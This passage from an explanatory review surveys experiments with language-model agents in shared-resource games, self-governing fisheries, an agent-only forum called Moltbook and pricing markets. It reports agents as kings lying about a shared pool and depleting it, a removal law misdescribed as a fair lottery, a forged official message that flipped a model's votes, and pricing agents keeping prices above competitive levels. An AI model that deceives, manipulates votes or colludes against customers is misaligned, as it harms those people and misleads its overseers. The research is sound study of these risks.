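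The experimenters used prompts to set how much each candidate should value its own reward against the group's. They told competitive candidates to try to do better than everyone else, individualistic ones to value their own reward, prosocial ones to value the group's reward, and altruistic ones to help the group even if this reduced their own reward.

Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer. They also did better than groups with a permanent leader, but that average combines good leaders with very bad ones. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

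| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 |

A group with a permanent prosocial leader harvested more than one that held elections, and shared the harvest more equally. But elections let voters avoid a bad leader. When candidates of all four types stood, voters strongly favoured the prosocial and altruistic ones, and the competitive ones often got no votes.

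Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the candidates' prompts rather than from voting. The leaderless groups consisted of eight neutral agents, while the groups with elections included up to three candidates whose prompts told them to put the group first. These candidates took small catches whether or not they won. To measure the effect of the election itself, an experimenter could keep the same four candidates and pick the leader at random.

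### Living under a boss or a king

Someone can hold power in a commons without being elected. In 2011 Ostrom, James Cox and James Walker published an experiment in which one member of a group of four could act after the others and take more than they could. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted the experiment for language models as a game of up to 12 rounds.

Four agents share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave in it doubles after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent that takes *z* dollars earns

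*z*/3 + *L*/4,

where *L* is what remains after everyone has taken. For every $3 an agent removes, it gains $1 directly and loses $0.75 from its share of the remainder. It is $0.25 better off, while the group as a whole loses $2.

In the equal game, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but acts last, after seeing what the others took. A king also acts last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth game, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others beforehand and may lie about it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per game:

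| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

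Greed alone poorly explains the collapses under a king. If the three others take $15 each, $75 remains. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, for a total of $20, and the pool refills. Over 12 rounds, that comes to $240. A selfish king who planned ahead would therefore preserve the pool until the last round. The GPT-4o and o3 kings came close to this in their successful runs, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

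Ignorance of the rules does not explain the collapses either. In a separate 50-question test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, but its groups under a king collapsed in the first or second round. In another test, o4-mini detected every false announcement about the pool, yet its groups also failed. Subjects who detected a lie could do little about it because they could not talk to one another, punish the king or depose him.

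### Laws written as programs

GovSim-SelfGovern, the fishery that Rehm published in September 2026, gives agents much more freedom. Its five members write laws as short computer programs, and each round has five steps:

1. The agents choose their catches.
2. They discuss the lake, and each may propose one law.
3. A checker runs each law on a copy of the world. If the law breaks a basic rule, its author sees the error and has up to two chances to repair it.
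4. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of its immediate effects, but not its code.
5. Laws with a majority take effect. The software runs them again in every later round until the agents repeal or amend them.

A law can limit catches, set the penalty for exceeding a limit, move fish between members' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member. Each agent needs seven tons of fish a round, and the group needs 35. An agent that gets less than seven tons and can't make up the difference from savings starves and is permanently eliminated.

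Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen series and Mistral, with five runs of each in every condition. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant: can yield 50 tons a round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight: shrinks until it yields 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small: shrinks until it yields 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

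To test the gain under abundance, Rehm paired each run that allowed laws with a run of the same model that did not. The outcome differed in 15 pairs, and the run that allowed laws did better in 12 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 3.5% of the time (*p* = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises *p* to .211, so the gain may not be real. The effect also varied by model. With laws allowed, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

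If laws did help, the reason may have been the process of making them rather than their enforcement. Writing a law makes an agent think about how many fish the group can catch without depleting the lake, and voting shows it what the others intend. In the contract experiments by Huang and colleagues, enforcement made little difference unless models were instructed to be selfish. An experimenter could test this in the fishery by letting the agents pass laws that the software never enforces.

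### Rescue laws that failed to pass

In the lake that is too small for all five agents, 147 of their 631 proposals would have removed members, either immediately or under some condition. Only 5 of the 147 passed. Across all three lakes, 35% of proposed laws that limited catches passed, compared with 1.6% of those whose ballots named someone for immediate removal.

Rehm concludes that the vote, not the drafting, was the bottleneck. However, many of the rejected laws were harsher than a healthy lake required. A full lake could feed four members, yet 91 of the 118 proposals that named victims would have removed at least two members at once. Some lakes may have been too depleted by then to feed four, but voters could still have had good reason to reject many of these laws.

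The one law among the 91 that passed came from a group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and removed four of the group's five members, including the law's author. Three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by length of service. The group's run was the only one with laws in this lake that lasted 12 rounds without starvation.

Three changes to the experiment help show what was missing. When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote, every removal law passed but only 15% of runs succeeded. Giving the agents extended reasoning instead raised the success rate to 27.5%. They proposed removals about as often as before but passed far more of them, and membership fell in every successful run. Starting the treasury with 100 tons also gave a 27.5% success rate, but all five members stayed in 10 of the 11 successful runs. Once the lake has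 shrunk, the group is 7 tons short each round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game if the agents passed a law to distribute it.

### When the ballot names a victim

Removal laws passed more often when they took effect later. To find out why, Rehm put edited versions of a law that one group had enacted to a vote. If the stock fell to a certain level, the law limited everyone to a bare minimum and removed any member whose catch and savings were too small. In one version, the stock was already below that level, so the ballot named an agent who would leave at once, and voters approved it 8% of the time. In the other, the removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons, and the ballot named nobody. Voters approved that version 55% of the time.

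The two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm separated these in a second round of votes:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9% | 15% |
| Removal if the stock falls to 10 tons | 33% | 55% |

Timing made more difference than naming. Naming lowered approval of a deferred removal by 39 percentage points when the voter was the one to be removed, but by less than 6 when it was someone else.

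About two thirds of those who voted on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so the voters did not simply overlook it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, approval fell for both versions, but the deferred one still passed 35% of the time, compared with 4% for the immediate one.

Rehm treats this as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than the harm it does. But a conditional removal is also a milder law, because the condition may never arise. In the live games, agents enacted 66 laws whose removals had not taken effect when they voted, and a removal followed in only 24 cases. A voter may therefore be consistent in accepting expulsion as a last resort while opposing it today.

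### One note, two opposite votes

The effect of wording is clearer in another of Rehm's tests. Agents voted on a law that would immediately and permanently remove one named agent, and only the name in it changed. Across 5,760 ballots, Rehm varied the state of the lake, whether the law named the voter or another agent, and a note at the start of the prompt. When the lake was too small for five agents, they approved their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with one about self-interest.

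The notes are short paragraphs, although Rehm's abstract attributes the swing to "a single sentence of framing". The note about duty calls willingness to pass such laws a virtue and promises that sacrifice will "be rewarded at the end of the game". An agent that believes this promise has a reason to vote yes that the other voters lack. In an appendix, Rehm accepts that the effect is an upper bound on what framing can do.

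Another note stated that removal was allowed only after a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning. It lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the victim would not survive lowered it by only 10. The law on the ballot met none of the stated conditions, so many voters may have been following the rules, and the difference does not necessarily show indifference to death. The required warning also resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, which the fishery otherwise lacks for removal.

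False information can have a similar effect. In an exploratory test on one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would change its vote. The most effective message was a forged official correction, which claimed that the lake was failing and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support afterwards. With this message, approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

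### Discovery or recall

Ostrom wrote that the fishers and farmers she studied did not have her design principles in mind when they made their rules. A language model's training text almost certainly contains both the principles and many examples of fishing quotas, taxes and welfare schemes. The dispute over data leakage in the naming game therefore applies more strongly here, because a law is easier to trace to its origins than a single letter.

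Many of the laws look like existing ones that the agents recalled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote progressive taxes and means-tested support for the poor. They also passed a law to save fish until the population could grow, which makes sense for fisheries in general but has no purpose in this game, where the population never grows.

But the agents proposed different laws in different situations. When the lake was too small, 23% of proposals would have removed members and 36% offered welfare. When the treasury started with 100 tons, removals fell to 6% of proposals and welfare rose to 59%. The agents seem to have chosen among institutions they already knew, based on what their situation allowed. Ostrom's cases suggest that this skill is valuable, since no single set of rules worked in all of them. To show that agents can invent an institution, an experiment would need a resource that familiar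 institutions fail to manage.

### What the experimenter wrote

The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern write laws under a constitution that Rehm wrote, and no law can change the voting procedure. The instructions for writing laws refer to a treasury, a penalty rate, a "poverty line" and a switch that takes an agent out of the game, so taxes, welfare and exile were available before any agent made a proposal. If the instructions had listed fishing seasons or tradable shares, the agents might have debated those instead.

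The checker also rejects any law whose catch limit would leave an agent with less than it needs to survive, and an agent that falls short even once is permanently eliminated. Members without savings therefore cannot take turns fishing, although many human communities have rules about when each person may harvest.

Enforcement is also part of the constitution. The software applies every law perfectly and at no loss to any agent, so no agent has to watch the lake or punish others. In all the self-organised groups that Ostrom and her colleagues studied, people had to do this work themselves.

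## What closed environments show about agents in the world

Rehm built perfect enforcement into the fishery, and this is one of many assumptions that may not hold outside a closed environment. How much these assumptions matter depends on whether the experimenter wants to learn about human societies or populations of deployed AI agents, because a false assumption can invalidate conclusions about one but not the other.

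Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists seven factors that can lead deployed agents to miscoordination, conflict or collusion: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack) and weak security. Experiments in closed environments have mostly covered networks, selection and commitment. They also tend to share some simplifications: the agents are few and often identical, their payoffs are fixed, they cannot leave, they have no owners to answer to, and they run on models that soon go out of use.

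### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tests whether the behaviour of small groups predicts that of large ones, using groups of up to 256 agents. To save money, the experimenters had each model write its strategies in advance as short programs, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for each of three games. In the first, players can contribute to a pot that doubles and is then split equally. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows. Players learn only how many others cooperated in the last round, so they cannot build reputations or punish particular offenders.

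The experimenters then imitated a market for AI assistants. Each of 512 simulated users had a model and an attitude, and played in groups of either 4 or 64. Users compared their payoff with that of a random other user, and were more likely to copy that user's model and attitude the further behind they were. The table shows the state of the population after 2,000 generations, where 0% is the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% the highest:

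| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Group size clearly changes the outcome, but part of the effect is arithmetic. A player who contributes a point to the shared pot gets back 2/*n*, where *n* is the group size. Contributing therefore loses the player 0.5 points in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64, so players in the larger group also have a stronger incentive to keep their points. An experimenter could keep this incentive constant by multiplying the larger group's pot by 32 instead of 2.

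Small groups also let cooperators benefit from meeting one another by chance. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators. Such a group does very well, which makes its members' attitude worth copying. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of cooperators.

The experimenters present their results as a sign of possible risks, not as a prediction of what deployed agents will do. The design leaves out most of the remedies that other experiments have tested, including talk, contracts and sanctions. But it resembles some existing situations. For example, crawlers that download web pages to train language models have knocked small code-hosting sites offline because so many requested pages at once.

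### Groups with different members

Pricing experiments give the clearest evidence about mixed populations. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents running on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing sellers. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but had no description of how customers would respond to prices. Two patient agents, with instructions to maximise profit over a long period, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Two that cared only about immediate profit ended up at the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues then varied the pairs:

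| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simple learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a simple learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |

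High prices are a form of cooperation between sellers, who face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of them keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, and then competes forever. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period when both keep prices high, *D* its profit in the period when it undercuts the other, and *N* its profit under competition. With a discount factor δ, keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

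*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (*C* = 1, *D* = 1.5, *N* = 0), the threshold is one third, the same as for tit-for-tat. Each seller has to meet this condition separately, so one impatient seller can break the arrangement. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices does not know when to retaliate, which makes its threat less credible.

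The difference in model size did not have the same effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Results from identical agents may therefore overstate how well a mixed population will cooperate, but only when the agents differ in certain ways.

### Changed payoffs and new models

Results from an experiment with one set of payoffs carry over to other situations only if agents respond sensibly when the payoffs change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tests this with SILICA, a set of five games for comparing language-model agents with people. In one of them, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of 100 points, and the responder either accepts the offer or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. In a modified version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so any offer below 40 is worth rejecting. Only one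 of 12 models adjusted its minimum acceptable offer correctly. Another, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, three of ten models defected in the last round although they had no incentive to. Last-round defection is the textbook prediction for the ordinary game, so these models may have repeated a familiar pattern, as Barrie and Törnberg suspect models do in the naming game. But all 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and only the one trained to reason passed the ultimatum test. Stronger models may well respond more to payoffs.

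Deployed agents may have no explicit payoffs. Anagnou and Salge point out that value-laden instructions and training determine what such an agent treats as important, so nobody can deduce its norms from a payoff table. In Rehm's votes on removal, a short note about duty or self-interest reversed the result.

Replacing the model can matter as much as changing the payoffs. In SILICA's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen3-4B never cooperated, while Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same series, always did. A model's tendency to cooperate also varies from game to game. In the experiment with hundreds of agents, Gemini's Selfish strategies maintained the shared pot fairly well in one game, but in another, its Collective strategies achieved only half of the possible total from the shared resource in groups of 64.

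Some results have recurred in newer models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to, and they later found the same with the newer GPT-5.2. Such results are a better basis for forecasts than those found with only one model.

### An agent-only social network

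Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026, differs from most closed environments in that its agents can leave and have owners who might step in. Most of the agents run on their owners' computers using OpenClaw, a free program that activates an agent at regular intervals. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading posts, commenting and perhaps writing a post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

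Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to determine how much of this came from the agents. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner may prompt it at any time. Li therefore calculated, for each agent,

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

If an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, its CoV is about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li reads as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% had one above 1, which Li attributes to human influence. None of the six phenomena that drew worldwide attention, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

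A security failure took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This allowed a partial check of Li's interpretation. Agents with irregular schedules made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours afterwards, far more than their share of the population. This fits the interpretation, but the coefficient of variation (CoV) is sensitive to interruptions. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 20 gaps, has a CoV of about 1.45. Post content also did not support the classification, since promotional language was about equally common among regular and irregular posters.

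Other evidence points to human involvement. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe.

Agents on Moltbook rarely kept up exchanges with one another. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. More than 91% of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Agents reciprocated only 3.3% of interactions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also finds less reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit.

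Norms depend on sanctions, which were also rare, at least in the form of votes. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step in the checklist, whereas limits on posting took effect immediately. Moltbook's formal rules worked much better than its informal ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to the instructions, because agents' behaviour changed when the instructions changed.

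Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that agents influenced one another. The average topic of discussion soon stabilised, but individual agents hardly responded to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and none stayed influential for long. They conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to make agents adapt to their society.

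Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from the activity of 148,000 agents. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them on outsiders. Both groups observed the platform without controlling it, so neither can easily rule out other causes. An owner who likes attention may tell an agent to write more of whatever was popular, which would look like sensitivity to rewards. Agents that copy the style of the page in front of them, as deployed agents seem to do elsewhere, would make each community more uniform even without enforcement. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook thinly imitates human behaviour or is a kind of social life that differs sharply from conversation and lasting relationships.

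Two dozen agents in the naming game quickly agreed on a letter, while agents on Moltbook influence each other only weakly, perhaps because the conditions differ. Agents in the naming game face the same narrow choice again and again, with their partners' recent choices listed in the prompt. On Moltbook they can write about anything and, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, have no lasting memory from one session to the next. Agents can form conventions under favourable conditions, but putting many of them on the same website does not seem to create those conditions. To find out which condition matters, an experimenter could run a small copy of the forum and give half of the agents a record of their past exchanges.

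After the Moltbook shutdown, about three quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous disappeared from the data. They probably did not decide to leave, since their owners first had to notice that the connection had failed. In experiments, exit is usually the agents' strategic choice, and it can greatly affect the outcome. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator secured about twice as much for its clients when they could not leave partway through the game.

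An owner may switch off an agent because of money or boredom, which no model of the agents' payoffs would include. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds "agent exit risks" to the dangers that Hammond and colleagues describe, but researchers have hardly begun to study exit risks in experiments.

### Language models in place of people

Human involvement complicates any study of deployed agents. Researchers who want to learn about human societies have the reverse problem, because language models have to stand in for the missing people. Simulated subjects are cheap and never get tired, and researchers can run them through the same history a hundred times. There is also evidence that they can be informative. Ashokkumar and colleagues report in *Nature* (2026) that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. When Argyle and colleagues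 (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents, the relationships between background, attitudes and voting in its answers were much the same as in the real ones.

Agents imitate people's survey answers more easily than their interactions with others. Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from interviews with about a thousand people. The agents reproduced many of those people's survey responses but were worse at reproducing their behavior in economic games with other players. SILICA shows a similar gap between first moves and later ones. In one of its games, four players each get 20 points a round and decide how much to put in a common pot. People typically begin by contributing about half and end at around 15%, as they discover that others are giving less. Eight of 11 models started close to the human level, but none ended close to it. Seven of them contributed more in the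 last round than in the first.

A much simpler program did better. It uses no language model and contributes according to what others have given, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. Punishment raises contributions among people, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, final contributions fell under punishment in four of the nine models that could be compared. Reversing the order in which the two moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma were listed lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Human subjects are sensitive to wording too, but an effect that large from the order of a list would make any experiment hard to interpret.

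Even a model that matches the human average may give misleading results. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to behave like an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting what people usually write, so unusual views and mistakes become too rare. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the group's average guess, GPT-4 agents favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but seldom chose less popular ones, though many people do. Giving agents different personalities in their prompts does not guarantee that they will behave differently.

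The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows that a crowd's behavior can depend on how its members differ, not just on their average. For example, 100 people in a square might each be willing to join a protest once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, one needs a single other protester, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the crowd were instead 100 copies of the average person, who waits for about 50 others, nobody would start. A simulation that used only average agents would therefore wrongly predict no protest in the first crowd.

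Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulations with language models. Fourteen compared their agents' average behaviour with human data. Only nine of those also compared how much behaviour varied, and most of the nine found less variation among agents than among people. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report variation alongside averages and, where agents vary too little, limit their conclusions to broad patterns of group behaviour rather than abandon the method. By this standard, such a simulation might show that a shared resource tends to collapse without communication, but researchers could not use it to estimate what share of real villages would lose their fisheries.

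Other researchers are more sceptical. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that language models fail to reproduce the distribution of human choices in economic games, and argue that the models lack the bodily need to survive that shapes human thinking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) worry that nobody can tell a genuine social effect from something the model picked up in training. The evidence from SILICA supports caution about anything that develops over repeated interaction, which includes most of what this field studies. That evidence comes from small models. A stronger model might imitate people better, but its developer's efforts to make it polite and fair could also make it less like a typical person.

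### What simple models are good for

A model's poor resemblance to people matters less when the model is used to test a general claim. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households from two groups move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Separate neighbourhoods form even when every household would be content in a mixed one. This single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that segregation can arise only if residents want it, though the model does not describe any particular city or explain why it is segregated.

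Several experiments in this field show that social patterns can form without certain conditions. Perolat and colleagues' apple gatherers established territories without any concept of property. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, agents settled on a common name even though they had no leader and none of them could see the whole population. These conclusions hold whether or not the agents resemble people.

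Researchers can also use a closed environment to isolate a cause. When Zhang and Shang removed the danger of running out of energy, transfers between agents almost stopped. Such an experiment shows only what can happen, and learning how often it happens in the world requires observation.

Adding realism can make causes harder to find. Wu and colleagues note that every added detail brings another assumption that might explain the result. Shi and colleagues, for example, compared four Amu Darya models. A researcher with only one of them might have attributed its outcome to the river rather than to how the farmers made decisions.

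### Studying agents in their own right

Some researchers would drop the comparison with people altogether. In *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, Bülbül (2026) proposes a new field to study relations among artificial agents. Its central concept is the "artificial social fact", adapted from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. He used "social fact" for collective patterns, such as language and law, that exist outside any individual and constrain what individuals do. An artificial social fact would be a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents, cannot be reduced to any one agent's behaviour, and then shapes the behaviour of other agents.

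Bülbül warns against reading human feelings into such patterns. Writing "I trust you" to another agent does not show that an agent trusts in the way a person does. A researcher can still measure whether it checks the other agent's work less often.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, ask what would make a population of agents a society. They propose four conditions:

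- Each agent pursues its own or its user's objective, even against the interests of the group.
- The agents live under shared rules that say what they may do and what happens if they break them.
- The agents make their own decisions and do not just carry out a fixed program.
- The population is large, and its members affect one another over a long time.

A team of agents that plan, write and review software fails the first condition because its members serve one goal. High-speed trading programs fail the third. Lee and colleagues conclude that no valid society of AI agents exists yet. They find the naming game too small and its agents too similar. If Li's estimates are right, most of Moltbook's agents would have trouble meeting the autonomy condition.

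A system can cause harm without meeting these demanding conditions. Two pricing agents are too few to be a society, but their customers still pay more. Lee and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to vary each condition in experiments, such as how many actions an agent may choose from or how often the platform audits it. Researchers could then find when a small-group result stops holding, which would be more informative than deciding whether to call the group a society.

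### Cooperation at other people's expense

Most of the experiments in this field count cooperation as success. In a market, however, the public usually wants sellers to compete. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much profit it will eventually make if it charges price *a* after seeing recent prices *s*. Once it has earned a profit π and seen the new prices *s*′, it updates the estimate:

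*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here α is the speed of learning, δ is the discount factor, and the last term is the best estimate available from the new situation. Because *s* includes the rival's last price, a program can learn that undercutting the rival brings a good profit at first but then leads to a price war. The programs had no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, but they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and a little below what a monopolist would charge.

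High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programs with no memory, which could not have punished anyone, restricted their output even more than programs with memory. The programs without memory had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain through rewards and punishments. Calvano and colleagues' programs meet this definition because they used temporary price wars as punishment.

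Earlier pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high, so it was doubtful that any company would use them. Language models remove this obstacle. In the study by Fish and colleagues, language-model agents quickly reached high prices when told only to maximise long-term profit. The agents had no information that their competitor was a machine.

Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices rose. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents with the first prompt also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, Fish and colleagues returned a run to an earlier point, replaced an agent's written reasoning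 with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Regulators would find such prompts hard to police, since neither mentions collusion.

Having more competitors offers some protection against collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, three patient sellers charged 36% above the competitive level, four charged 11% above it, and five charged only 3% above it. Calvano and colleagues also found less collusion as the number of sellers grew, though still a good deal with three or four. Larger groups cooperate less here, as they did in the shared pot, but in a market this benefits the public. Mixing different pricing programs may also help, but the evidence conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that it broke up collusion, while Fish and colleagues still found high prices when sellers used different algorithms.

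Sellers can collude in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms divided up a market without talking to one another, each specialising in different goods. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which sellers and the platform that hosted them separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents, programs that buy things for customers. The customers lost out even though the sellers and the platform had made no agreement.

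Groups can also cooperate by shutting others out, as when communities in Rehm's fishery exile members. Reputation systems risk excluding people in a similar way. In a thought experiment by Darius and colleagues, norms that emerge among AI agents in a welfare system turn into an unofficial social score. The scenario is imagined, but agents in the donor game readily use records of past conduct to decide whom to help.

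A first step towards telling wanted from unwanted cooperation is to count everyone it affects. Suppose that each unit of a product takes 2 dollars to make, and that eight customers would pay up to 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 dollars for one unit each:

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dollars | 8 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| 6 dollars | 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

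Scoring only the sellers makes a higher price look like successful cooperation, even though it is a loss once customers are counted. Few simulations include outsiders such as these customers, so a high group score often doesn't show whether the agents' cooperation does more good than harm overall.

Economists test for collusion by looking for rewards and punishments, which separate deliberate cooperation from a failure to learn. This test can't distinguish collusion from other kinds of cooperation, because tit-for-tat players and villages with grazing rules also use rewards and punishments to keep cooperation going. Asking what the agents intend doesn't help much either. Keppo and colleagues would have regulators judge pricing agents by their conduct and its effect on prices, because companies understand little of how the models reach their decisions. They also suggest limiting the data that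 competitors share, encouraging a variety of algorithms and checking whether a merger would give sellers the same goals. *Institutional AI* proposes public "governance graphs" to control collusion among language-model firms.

These remedies suit markets in which competition is plainly desirable. The fishery is less clear-cut. Fishers who agree to catch less sell less fish that month, as a cartel would, but they sell far more over a whole year because the lake does not run out of fish. Their agreement therefore benefits customers too, which it would not do if the lake were in no danger of running out.
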